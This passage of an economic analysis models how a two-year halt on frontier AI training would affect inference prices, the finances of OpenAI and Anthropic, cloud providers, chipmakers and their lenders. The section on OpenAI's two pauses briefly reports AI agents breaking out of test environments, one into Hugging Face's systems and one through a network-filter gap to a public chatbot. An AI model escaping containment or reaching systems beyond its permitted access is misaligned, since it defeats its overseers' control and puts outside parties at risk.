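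Some of the fall in prices might never show up in list prices. Developers rarely reprice closed models, so they might instead raise usage limits, speed up responses or let a model reason for longer at the same price. A subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee would get more for it, but the developer would earn nothing extra unless the better service attracted new subscribers or persuaded existing ones to move to a more expensive plan.

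Customers could also use more compute without asking for more answers. A model can often do better on a hard problem if it reasons at greater length or makes several attempts and keeps the best one, so extra inference can replace some of the training that a halt forbids. Epoch AI treats training and inference compute as partly interchangeable, though in practice only over a limited range. Many customers could also move to a stronger model. In December 2025, nine-tenths of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored about 0.6 or less on an index of capability, while the best available model scored above 0.7. Larger models generally need more compute for each token, so if lower prices drew customers towards them, customers would use more compute even if the number of tokens stayed the same. Switching models may be the easiest way for customers to use the released compute in the first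 months, because they can do it far faster than they can redesign their work.

The formula's final weakness is that it applies one elasticity to a very large change. Demirer and colleagues observed hosts adjusting their prices from day to day. Nobody has observed supply double at once across the whole frontier market. The customers who respond first to a small discount are also probably the keenest.

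### Gains, losses and timing

Heavy users would gain most from cheaper inference. A software company that runs agents all day would see its large inference bill fall, and customers who now hit limits at peak hours would get the service they wanted. Start-ups, universities and safety researchers who rent chips directly would also pay less. Hobbyists and small businesses might take up tasks that aren't worth today's prices. When existing customers pay less for the same work, their gain is mostly the developers' loss, so the benefit to society as a whole comes from the additional uses.

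Companies that sell cheap models would lose part of their advantage. After allowing for measured capability and other features, Demirer and colleagues find open-weight models 87% cheaper than closed ones. If the price of a closed model fell 46%, from $10 to $5.40 per million tokens, an equally capable open-weight model at $1.30 would still be much cheaper, but the saving from choosing it would shrink from $8.70 to $4.10. Some customers would decide that the smaller saving was no longer worth the trouble. Firms that host open-weight models would be affected most, although those that rent their chips on short contracts would also save on rent. OpenRouter listed 90 such hosting firms by late 2025. Any that had signed a long lease near the autumn peak would be paying above the market rate.

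A developer could probably move its own standard hardware from research to serving customers within days or weeks. Staff would have to stop the research jobs, load a finished model onto the chips and direct requests to them, which a developer that already shifts chips between research and customers knows how to do. Customer demand peaks during working hours, so the chips would not stay busy around the clock. Research can fill the quiet hours today, but under a halt only safety research and work that customers agreed to postpone could do so.

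Moving capacity between companies takes longer and costs more. Either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their agreement with 90 days' notice. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, estimates that an emergency move off SpaceX's chips would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, reconfigured systems and slower service. The H200s that Anthropic is giving up will reach their next tenant in early 2027, at least a month after SpaceX began looking for one.

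Customers would be the slowest to respond. In the Microsoft Azure data that Demirer and colleagues studied, about half of firms used only one model in a given month, and most of the others put more than 90% of their use into a single model. Companies with such settled habits would not double their use of AI within a week of a price drop, so the extra capacity would reach the market long before most of the new demand. Prices would therefore probably fall furthest in the first months of a halt.

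## How would the companies that build the models fare?

Lower prices would hurt developers, but a halt would also stop the work they spend the most on. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both suggested that each model earns enough to pay for its own development, and that their companies lose money because they are already paying for the next, more expensive one. If they are right, a halt should make developers profitable almost immediately. OpenAI's accounts for 2025 do not support this. Anthropic's accounts for 2026 come closer to supporting it, provided the company could stop paying for chips it no longer needed.

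### OpenAI's accounts for GPT-5

The most careful test of the claim is *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI. It estimates what OpenAI earned and spent between 7 August and 11 December 2025, when GPT-5 was its main model. The available figures describe the whole company, so the estimate covers everything OpenAI sold, including older models. The last column below adds what a training halt would probably do to each line.

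| Line | Billions of dollars | Under a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.0 | Rises or falls with prices and use |
| Inference | −4.0 | Continues |
| Staff who run and support the models | −1.0 | Continues |
| Sales and marketing | −0.5 | Probably rises |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | −0.2 | Continues |
| Microsoft's share of revenue (about 20%) | −1.2 | Continues while the agreement lasts |
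| Research in the four months before launch | −5.0 | Falls as OpenAI sheds chips and researchers |

Inference costs were about two thirds of revenue. That left a gross margin (the share of revenue remaining after the direct cost of the service) of around 30%, compared with the 60% to 80% typical of software companies. Free ChatGPT users accounted for 40% to 50% of the inference spending.

The staff and marketing figures are less certain. Most of the staff cost is stock, and Sevilla and colleagues assumed that 40% of it went to running models, the same share as for compute. For marketing, press reports gave $300 million for all of 2024 but $2 billion for the first half of 2025. They concluded that the second figure included the cost of serving free users, which they left out because they had already counted it under inference.

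After all four running costs, the median estimate of OpenAI's operating margin is −5%, with a range from −30% to 10%. So if research had cost OpenAI nothing, it would have roughly broken even before paying Microsoft and lost about $1 billion afterwards. On these accounts, ending research would have removed most of the loss but would not have made the company profitable.

A halt would also give developers longer to recover their spending on each model. GPT-5 brought in about $2 billion of gross profit in four months, against $5 billion of research spending in the four months before its launch. At that rate of profit, recovering the $5 billion would have taken ten months. GPT-5 did not have that long, partly because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. No such rival could appear during a two-year halt, and two years of profit at the same rate would total $12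 billion.

But that calculation uses gross profit, which doesn't subtract spending on staff, marketing and administration. If a model only breaks even each month after those are paid, it never recovers its research cost, however long it stays on sale. Sevilla and colleagues think gross margin is the better guide to long-run profits because marketing costs usually grow more slowly than revenue. That is reasonable for a company whose revenue triples every year, as OpenAI's was, but in a halt revenue might grow slowly or shrink.

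Research spending would not fall to zero immediately. If 40% of staff pay counts as running costs, as assumed, the other 60%, about $1.8 billion over the four months, counts as research. A developer that expected to resume training in two years would want to keep many of its research staff, perhaps on safety work.

### Anthropic's accounts for 2026

Revenue has since grown much faster than the cost of serving customers, at least at Anthropic. The company reported revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter of 2026. By You's estimate, compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion, so everything else cost roughly $8 billion. If half of the compute bill was for capability research, ending that research would have turned the loss into a profit of about $4.4 billion, or 26% of revenue.

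Anthropic would earn that profit only if it could stop paying for the chips. It could presumably drop its expensive short-term rentals first, but it has also signed long contracts for later years. If it had to keep paying, it would try to sell the extra capacity to customers, and the result would depend on how much more they bought at lower prices. The table applies the revenue changes calculated earlier for a single developer to Anthropic's third quarter.

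| Research chips | Revenue, $ billion | Operating result, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Still used for research (actual quarter) | 17.0 | −0.6 |
| Handed back, with prices unchanged | 17.0 | +4.4 |
| Sold as inference, elasticity 1.2 | 19.2 | +1.6 |
| Sold as inference, elasticity 0.8 | 14.1 | −3.5 |
| Sold as inference, elasticity 0.6 | 10.4 | −7.2 |

These are rough illustrations. They assume that all revenue moves with the price of inference, although many customers pay fixed subscriptions, and that all other costs stay constant. The second row is also optimistic, because a cloud company that took back the chips would look for someone else to run models on them, and the added supply would lower prices anyway. Still, the gap between the rows is much larger than any likely error in the quarter's accounts. Whether a halt makes Anthropic profitable depends more on what happens to the chips than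 on the end of research.

Developers with the smallest businesses serving customers would fare worst. Z.ai spent about 95% of its compute budget on research and development in 2025, so a halt would stop nearly everything it uses compute for and leave it with a small business serving customers. Any developer still running at a loss would also find it harder to raise money. Investors have long tolerated losses at fast-growing companies such as Uber, which ran up a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year. Sevilla and colleagues point out that even an unprofitable model helps a developer raise funds because it demonstrates progress. During a halt, a developer could not show such progress, and investors would have to judge it on the models it already had.

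### When nobody has a newer model

Today a developer can escape price competition by releasing a better model. It couldn't do that during a halt, so sellers of similar models with idle chips would keep undercutting one another until prices neared running costs. A chip shortage prevents this, because a seller gains nothing by undercutting a rival if it lacks the capacity to serve the rival's customers. But a halt would remove much of the shortage at the same time as it stopped models from improving.

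AI companies could cut prices a long way and still cover the cost of inference. In 2025 OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on inference for paying users and had revenue of $13.1 billion, so it spent 34 cents on this compute for each dollar of revenue. Anthropic spent at most about 15 cents per dollar in the first half of 2026. It could therefore cut its prices by about 85% and still cover the compute it uses to serve paying customers, but it would have almost nothing left for its other costs. If its prices had halved and customers had bought no more than before, its third-quarter revenue would have been $8.5 billion, barely enough to cover its roughly $8 billion of costs other than compute.

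Open-weight models add to the pressure, because the companies that host them do not have to recover research costs through their prices. According to the June issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

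The size of this gap depends on whom the halt covers. If it covers everyone, including the makers of open-weight models, the gap would stay at about 8 points for two years. Customers with the hardest tasks would keep paying for closed models, and price pressure would come mainly from other frontier developers. The number of frontier sellers would stay small because no newcomer could train a competing model. Sevilla and colleagues note that profits are often high in such markets because customers have limited alternatives. However, the halt would also give each seller spare chips and a reason to undercut the others.

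If the halt covers only the largest developers, open-weight models could match the frozen frontier in about four months at their recent pace. The leaders would then spend the remaining twenty months selling something that customers could get elsewhere at close to running cost. Catching up might take longer than four months, since followers could no longer copy new methods from the leaders. But the frontier would stay still, and because commercial inference continues, followers could still buy answers from the leaders' models and train their own models on those answers.

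A developer would do worse still if the halt applied to it but not to its direct competitors. It would face models better than its own, as OpenAI did when Gemini 3 Pro came out, but it would have no new model on the way.

The date the halt began would matter too. The company with the best model at that point would keep its lead until the halt ended, while a company a few weeks from finishing a better model would be left with its older one. A rule that let developers release models they had already trained would favour those with the most unreleased models.

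### What could still set firms apart

Developers could still set their products apart after a halt, because companies pay for the whole service and a developer can improve much of it without training a more capable model. It can add connections to a customer's files and software, answer faster, fail less often or take on legal responsibility for how it handles data. An assistant that has stored two years of a company's instructions and past work is harder to replace than a text model without that record. Most firms in the Azure data already used one model for nearly everything, which suggests that small price differences don't quickly lead them to switch.

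How well a company fared would probably depend most on how cheaply it could run its models. When several firms sell similar models, the price cannot stay far above the second-cheapest seller's costs, and the cheapest seller keeps the difference between that price and its own costs. Sevilla and colleagues expect better algorithms to make models many times cheaper to run each year. Engineers who now work on training could work on lowering running costs instead, as long as the rule allowed it. Google, which has its own chips, would start with an advantage over developers that rent theirs.

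Developers could also set themselves apart by specialising, as Anthropic has done by concentrating on software development. Fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model with further training on a narrow body of data, could help them specialise further. A developer might use a hospital group's records to make a model better at that group's paperwork. Whether a halt would permit this depends on how officials distinguish adapting a model from making it more capable. A strict rule would leave developers more alike.

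Advertising would give OpenAI a way to use spare chips without selling more inference. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that advertisements in ChatGPT could bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year without user growth. A developer with idle capacity could give free users a better model at little extra cost, and so keep them on the site longer. Developers that sell mostly to businesses have less scope for this.

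The companies would spend some of their research savings on winning customers. OpenAI spent less than 10% of its revenue on sales and marketing in the four-month GPT-5 period, while Adobe, Intuit, Salesforce and ServiceNow spend roughly 27% to 35%. At 30%, OpenAI would have spent $1.8 billion in that period instead of $0.5 billion, and would have made a clear loss instead of breaking even. The increase might be much smaller, since mature firms such as Microsoft and Oracle spend 9% to 15%.

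### OpenAI's two pauses

The nearest direct evidence comes from OpenAI, which twice stopped part of its training in 2026 while it continued to sell its models. In July, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also found that its next model, Astra, might reach its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from tasks that software can grade, for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, and delayed many other Astra jobs until engineers could move them to more secure systems. Smaller training runs continued, and engineers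 moved safety research first.

Customers noticed little when OpenAI partly paused training. According to *The Price of Safety Claims*, a commentary on the August announcement, Altman said that near-term products would not suffer, although OpenAI had told the White House about delays to its release plans. Astra was on sale by 11 September, and demand was so high that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). This shortage of capacity a few weeks after the pause fits the view that developers were still rationing compute. It does not show how much released compute customers would absorb, because OpenAI did not explain in its August statement what happened to the idle research chips.

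The second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run used a gap in OpenAI's network filters to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause covered only internal development, and ChatGPT and the public API kept running, according to Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI abandoned the affected run and planned to start again from scratch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. News of the restart spread only later in October, through reports such as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training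 after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI has put no dollar figure on either pause, though it cited "great cost and delays to frontier research" in its August statement. The clearest number is for automated monitoring of what models do in training and testing, which uses extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference being monitored. OpenAI does not bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The cost applies only to monitored work, much of which would end in a halt. Applying the same checks to all the inference in the GPT-5 accounts would have cost OpenAI another $0.8 billion over four months.

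These episodes show that a developer can stop much of its frontier research and still serve the public, but they reveal very little about profits in a long halt. Each pause lasted about two weeks, a small part of even GPT-5's short life. OpenAI could keep its researchers, contracts and investors because everyone expected training to resume. Astra was far enough along in August to go on sale within weeks, so customers never faced a long period without a new model.

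OpenAI's pause also differed from a general halt in its competitive effect, because its rivals kept training. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a later statement in which the company said that pausing carried a competitive disadvantage and that a developer holding back alone can lose ground. A halt that bound every developer would remove that disadvantage, but developers would slowly lose pricing power because none of them would have anything new to sell. Two weeks is far too short for that loss to appear.

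### Safety, or relief from competition?

A shared slowdown might save developers money, so people have asked why their leaders support one. The developers say they are worried about safety. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Altman thinks the shift towards safety will have a cost but is worth making to maintain confidence in how American companies develop AI. Amodei gave similar reasons for delaying Anthropic's next model. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and was not responding to any particular incident.

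Developers may also have a financial motive for wanting a slowdown. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, observes that a coordinated slowdown could ease the pressure on developers, who have to pay for one round of research after another while also finding enough chips for their customers. The GPT-5 accounts show why this might appeal to them. If the model had been on sale for ten months instead of four, its gross profit would have covered the research that came just before it. Altman raised the possibility of a joint pause with rivals in the same week that OpenAI ran short of capacity for its Pro plan. Some chatbot subscribers have sued the leading developers over an alleged agreement to slow down.

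Hsiao adds that public evidence does not establish cost pressure as the motive, and some of the companies' actions are hard to explain that way. OpenAI lost time and money during its two pauses while competitors carried on, so it got none of the cost relief that a joint slowdown might bring. Anthropic's delay has the same drawback. Safety concerns explain these actions better, although a company might also pause alone to protect its reputation after a security failure or to avoid stricter regulation.

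Public support for a joint slowdown is weaker evidence of a developer's motive, because a developer concerned with either profit or safety would give it. A slowdown also makes more financial sense for developers than a full halt. A developer that cared only about profit would want every company to release new models less often, with its own lead intact and open-weight rivals under the same limits. It would have good reason to fear a halt that left it selling the same model for two years against similar ones. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for slower progress and shared limits, and Amodei opposes an outright stop, but someone worried about both safety and foreign competition could hold the same position.

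## What would happen to cloud providers, chipmakers and their lenders?

Developers rent most of their chips, so they would still owe rent during a halt, and many of the companies they rent from have loans to repay. Long contracts would protect the large cloud companies at first. Chipmakers would lose sales sooner, because new orders depend on how fast the stock of chips needs to grow. Suppliers that borrowed heavily to serve one or two developers would be most at risk.

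### Where a dollar of training money goes

Money that Anthropic budgets for training may go towards rent on leased chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such lease. An equipment company, AI XPV Platform, borrows from investors to buy racks of Google's AI chips (TPUs) and leases them to Anthropic for five years. It uses the rent to pay the investors interest and return their money. Anthropic separately pays a data-centre operator, Fluidstack, to house the racks. Fluidstack pays rent to the companies that own the buildings, and they use it to repay their construction loans.

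Most of the dollar therefore repays money already spent. The rack suppliers are paid on delivery, and the builders are paid as they work. A halt would remove one reason to rent the chips, but the loans would remain. As long as Anthropic kept paying, it would bear the whole loss, minus whatever it earned by using the chips for customers. If it stopped paying, the loss would pass to the equipment company, which has no other business, and then to the investors and anyone who had guaranteed their loans.

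Most of the borrowed money pays for chips. The equipment company's investors committed $34.5 billion for just over one gigawatt of TPU systems. Five data-centre projects for Anthropic raised about $15.2 billion for 1.43 gigawatts, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt. On these figures, about three quarters of the borrowing per gigawatt pays for chips and a quarter pays for buildings and power connections. Buildings probably make up a larger share of the full cost, because site owners also put in their own money.

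A halt would affect spending that isn't yet under contract differently. If Anthropic had planned to sign another lease next spring and decided not to because of a halt, the chipmaker would lose an order and the builder would lose a contract, but nobody would default. The lender would keep its money and look for another borrower. How a halt divides its losses between developers and suppliers therefore depends on how much of the planned spending is already under contract.

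### Contracts that keep the bill running

Anthropic's contracts are the best documented because of its stock-market filing. On 2 November the company disclosed $895.4 billion of future commitments, mostly for compute. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, with payments continuing until 2045. An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion and the first year's payments to $70.7 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Much of this money is for capacity that suppliers have not yet delivered, so Anthropic does not owe it today.

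The first year's payments under these contracts total $70.7 billion. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue would be about $68 billion a year, so if a halt stopped revenue from growing, the payments would exceed it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases.

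The hardest commitments to escape are take-or-pay contracts, which require the customer to pay for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts Anthropic's minimum bill at $121.3 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. A halt would not change these minimums. If Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google, it must pay the difference, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on a draft of the filing.

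However, Sean notes that Anthropic pays only as the cloud companies hand over capacity. To collect the money during a halt, the cloud companies would have to finish their data centres and fill them with chips. Take-or-pay contracts would therefore keep some construction and chip orders going. Anthropic and a cloud company might also agree to postpone delivery, so that Anthropic would not pay rent on chips it could not use and the cloud company would not have to buy them. The chipmaker, which is not a party to the contract, would then bear more of the loss.

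An early-termination clause shifts the loss to the supplier much sooner. Anthropic's original agreements with SpaceX ran until May 2029, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison quotes. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put their total value at almost $45 billion. But either side could leave on 90 days' notice, so at any time Anthropic was committed to only about three monthly payments of $1.25 billion, a twelfth of the total.

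Anthropic and SpaceX have since enlarged the deal. Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and neither side can give notice until the initial periods end, in January 2027 for one agreement and March for the other. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Anthropic, Amended* that Anthropic could leave the first by early April and the second by the end of May. SpaceX would then have to find other tenants in a market without training demand. A customer that Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. Investors could easily have underestimated how firm the contracts were. In June, SpaceX had cited the 90-day exit as its reason for not filing them with the US securities regulator (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*).

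About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is subject to termination rights or to conditions that might not be met. Some suppliers must first raise money, find a site or obtain permits. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a neocloud, ends if Lambda cannot secure a lease on its facility. A halt would make lenders more cautious, so more suppliers would fail to meet their conditions and Anthropic would owe less. This would save Anthropic little in the first twelve months, when only $4.3 billion of the conditional money is due.

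Long contracts often include a change-of-law clause, which sets out who pays if a new law makes the deal illegal or more expensive. Depending on its wording, the clause could let a developer cancel its reserved capacity after a halt or require both sides to renegotiate the price. Reuters' list of grounds for ending Anthropic's largest contracts includes default and a serious breach that the supplier fails to fix, but not a change of law. The contracts may still contain such a clause, because Anthropic blacked out large parts of the versions it published, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

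Without such a clause, a developer would have to argue that the government had prevented it from carrying out the contract. That argument would be weak in a training halt, because Anthropic could still legally rent the chips, pay for them and use them to serve customers. It would have less use for them, but courts rarely release a buyer because a deal has become less profitable. A complete shutdown of AI services would give the developer a much better case.

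### Hyperscalers, Oracle and the neoclouds

OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the large contracts. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026) lists $730.4 billion of signed compute contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. The next largest buyer, Microsoft, has $70.9 billion. These totals include maximum amounts that buyers may never reach, so they are more useful for seeing who depends on whom than for predicting payments. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms, so its suppliers' losses in a halt are harder to predict than those of Anthropic's suppliers.

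| Type of provider | How it pays for construction | Dependence on the two developers | Main danger in a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Cash from other businesses, plus growing debt | Large contracts, but many other customers | Spare capacity and losses on shares in the developers |
| Oracle | More debt relative to its earnings | OpenAI accounts for all of its roughly $300 billion in the tracker | OpenAI cancels, delays or cannot pay |
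| Neoclouds | Heavy borrowing, often against a customer's contract | Often one or two large customers | No replacement customer and no new loan |

Capital spending is straining even the hyperscalers' finances. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) puts the combined capital expenditure of Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at about $700 billion for 2026. Analysts expect all five to have negative free cash flow next year, meaning their operations will bring in less cash than they spend on construction and equipment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *America’s biggest companies are burning cash on AI. It’s risky for everyone*. In one recent quarter, Google spent $1.15 on these for every dollar of cash its business generated.

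A halt could improve cloud providers' cash flows. These companies still make accounting profits but are short of cash because they are building so fast. Buying fewer chips would leave them with more cash within a few months, even if they also had to write down the value of chips they already owned. They could also use spare capacity for search or advertising, or rent it to other cloud customers.

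Amazon, Google and Microsoft also own shares in Anthropic. Amazon booked a $16.8 billion gain on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*), and a fall in Anthropic's value could reverse some of it. A cloud company with a large stake in its customer has more reason than an ordinary lender to postpone payments if demanding them would push the customer into default.

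Oracle has fewer ways to absorb a loss. Cutting its purchases would save cash, but AIStockWire lists no second large AI customer that could take over capacity built for OpenAI. Oracle could keep most of its revenue during a halt if OpenAI kept paying, but it would be in a weak bargaining position if OpenAI asked to renegotiate.

Neoclouds would find it hardest to borrow. Anthropic has warned that some of its suppliers depend on outside financing and might deliver late or not at all if that money became scarce. In an October post quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had almost closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. Musk runs SpaceX, which competes with the neoclouds, so his claim calls for some caution, but the conditions in the Lambda contract show that the financing risk is real.

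Ramzanali expects that in an AI crash, hyperscalers would stop building first at sites they do not own, and some neoclouds would close. His scenario begins when investors lose faith in AI's returns generally, but in a training halt, customers would still be paying for existing models. A neocloud that served many businesses would therefore be more likely to survive than one that had built a single cluster for training.

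### Why chip orders would fall more than chip use

Customers order chips to expand their stock and to replace old ones, so a fairly small drop in the total number they need can cause a large drop in orders.

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and demand grows to 2.6 times its size each year, as capacity did over the past year. Leaving aside replacements, buyers need 160 new units to reach 260. Now suppose a halt releases 22.5 units, the worldwide share estimated earlier. Demand for permitted uses starts at 77.5 units and, growing at the same rate, reaches 201.5 after a year. Buyers already have 100 units, so they need 101.5 more. Orders are therefore 37% lower than they would have been without the halt, although demand is only 22.5% lower.

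The drop is much larger if demand also grows more slowly without new models. If demand grows by a factor of only 1.6 in the year, it reaches 124 units, and buyers need 24 new ones. The world would then use 24% more compute than before the halt, but chipmakers would sell 85% less than they had planned.

By the same reasoning, buyers could go without ordering anything until demand fills the existing stock. If demand starts at *D*, the stock is *S* and demand multiplies by *g* each year, this takes ln(*S*/*D*)/ln(*g*) years. For one developer, redeployment raises the supply for customers from 45 units to 95. Worldwide, demand has to grow from 77.5 units to 100.

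| Case | Demand multiplies by 2.6 a year | Demand multiplies by 1.6 a year |
|---|---|---|
| One developer, 45 to 95 units | 9 months | 19 months |
| World, 77.5 to 100 units | 3 months | 7 months |
| World, with a year of planned deliveries on the way | 15 months | 31 months |

The developer figures are the better guide for suppliers that sell mainly to frontier developers. Nvidia sells to almost everyone, so its position is closer to the world figures. Nobody knows how fast demand would grow if models stopped improving, so the slower growth rate is an assumption chosen to show how much the results depend on demand.

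All six figures assume that prices stay constant, that every released chip can serve customers and that owners retire no chips. Each assumption probably makes the estimated gap in orders too long. Lower prices would attract more use, some research chips would be poorly suited to serving customers, and owners would have to replace old chips. Newer chips also serve customers more cheaply, so some cloud companies would keep buying them even while older ones sat idle.

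The first two rows understate the length of the gap because they leave out deliveries already on the way. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. The last row shows the result if a full year of planned chips still arrived and buyers could cancel none. The world's stock would grow to 260 units, and demand growing at the slower rate would not catch up until seven months after a two-year halt ended. If buyers could cancel some orders, the gap would be shorter, but chipmakers would lose those sales immediately.

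Chip orders would also depend on when developers expected training to resume. If they believed it would resume on a known date, they would start ordering a year or more in advance, and the second year of a halt could be a good one for chipmakers. If they expected an extension, they would wait. Construction firms would follow a similar pattern, since owners have good reason to complete a half-finished building but can easily delay one they haven't started.

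### What an idle chip costs

Chips lose value quickly whether or not anyone uses them. If a company buys a chip for $35,000 and writes off the cost evenly over four years, the chip loses $24 of value a day, or $32 if the company writes it off over three years. For 3.6 million such chips, roughly the number of H100 equivalents that a halt at the end of 2025 would have released, the loss would be $32 billion to $42 billion a year. These figures are illustrative because the real chips vary in age and price.

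An owner bears this loss even when the chip is rented out, but the rent then offsets it. At the mid-October rent of $2.74 an hour, an H100 earned $66 a day, while the chip and its cooling might use $3 of electricity. An owner with an idle chip would therefore gain by renting it out at almost any price above $3 a day, even though it would take $27 to $35 a day to cover both the electricity and the write-off.

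Rents could easily fall into that range. Earlier calculations for a single developer gave a 46% drop in the price of inference at an elasticity of 1.2 and a 61% drop at 0.8. If chip rents fell by the same percentages, an H100 would earn about $36 or $26 a day. The owner would barely cover its costs in the first case and lose money in the second, even with the longer write-off. The smaller price drops calculated for the whole world, 19% and 27%, would leave rents of about $53 and $48 a day. These figures leave out interest, staff and the cost of the building.

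Lower rents reduce the value of chips, which weakens any loan secured on them. For example, a neocloud might borrow $70 million against chips worth $100 million. If the chips lose 40% of their value, the lender has a $70 million claim on $60 million of equipment. This need not cause a problem while the neocloud's customer keeps paying. But if the customer leaves, or the neocloud needs a new loan, the lender can no longer count on recovering the full $70 million by selling the chips.

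### Who pays if Anthropic stops paying

The vehicle that leases TPUs to Anthropic has $34.5 billion of debt, made up of $30 billion of senior debt, which is repaid first, and $4.5 billion of junior debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. If a sale raises too little to repay the senior investors, Broadcom covers their shortfall, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion, but it doesn't cover the junior investors' losses.

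The table shows who would lose money if Anthropic defaulted with the full $34.5 billion outstanding.

| Sale of the racks raises | Broadcom pays | Junior investors lose | Senior investors lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | Nothing | $2.5 billion | Nothing |
| $25 billion | $5 billion | $4.5 billion | Nothing |
| $15 billion | $15 billion | $4.5 billion | Nothing |

The junior investors would lose everything if the racks sold for $30 billion or less, which is only 13% below the total debt. The senior investors would lose money only if the racks sold for less than $1 billion or Broadcom failed to pay. They accept lower interest for this safety, with the larger part of the senior debt paying 5.75% compared with 8.5% on the junior debt.

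A default today would involve smaller sums than the table shows. The investors release their money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, and Epoch AI expects them to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027. Each rent payment from Anthropic also reduces the debt. The table is therefore close to a worst case for this vehicle.

However, a halt would strain all the protections at once. Lenders usually expect to be able to sell the equipment when one borrower fails. After a halt, Anthropic would have less reason to keep the racks, other developers would have spare chips, and Broadcom would be losing orders just as it had to pay for Anthropic's default.

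Broadcom has taken on further risk from Anthropic by agreeing to accept up to $42 billion of its promissory notes in place of cash rent on chips. Rijo reports an interest rate of 9%, or 13% on notes issued while Anthropic is in breach, and the interest is added to the debt each quarter. At 9%, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to $1.19 billion after two years. The notes would help Anthropic conserve cash during a halt, but Broadcom would wait longer to be paid, and the growing debt would be owed by a financially weaker company.

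In October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance another $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment for Anthropic, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. Deliveries start in 2027. Broadcom again supports the chips' resale value, by an amount equal to the senior debt, according to 杨's *四大华尔街巨头630亿美元豪掷Anthropic算力，博通为芯片残值托底*. Blackstone alone has committed to the junior part. Shortly before the deal, Chang (2026) reported in *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return* that Anthropic was offering Blackstone a total return above 10% as financing costs rose.

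Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to limit compute growth soon, because investors would lend against a developer's promise to pay if a financially stronger company shared the risk. The October deal supports that view, though the financing cost more. But the argument depends on developers' revenue continuing to grow quickly, and a halt would put that growth in doubt.

Data centres should hold their value as collateral better than chips. A building with a large power connection can house later generations of chips, and such sites are scarce. Google has promised to cover part of the loss on Anthropic's five data-centre projects if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At one of them, Lake Mariner, that promise takes effect only when each lease begins. Until then, investors depend on the developer, TeraWulf, to finish the buildings, so a halt during construction would affect them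 before Google's promise took effect.

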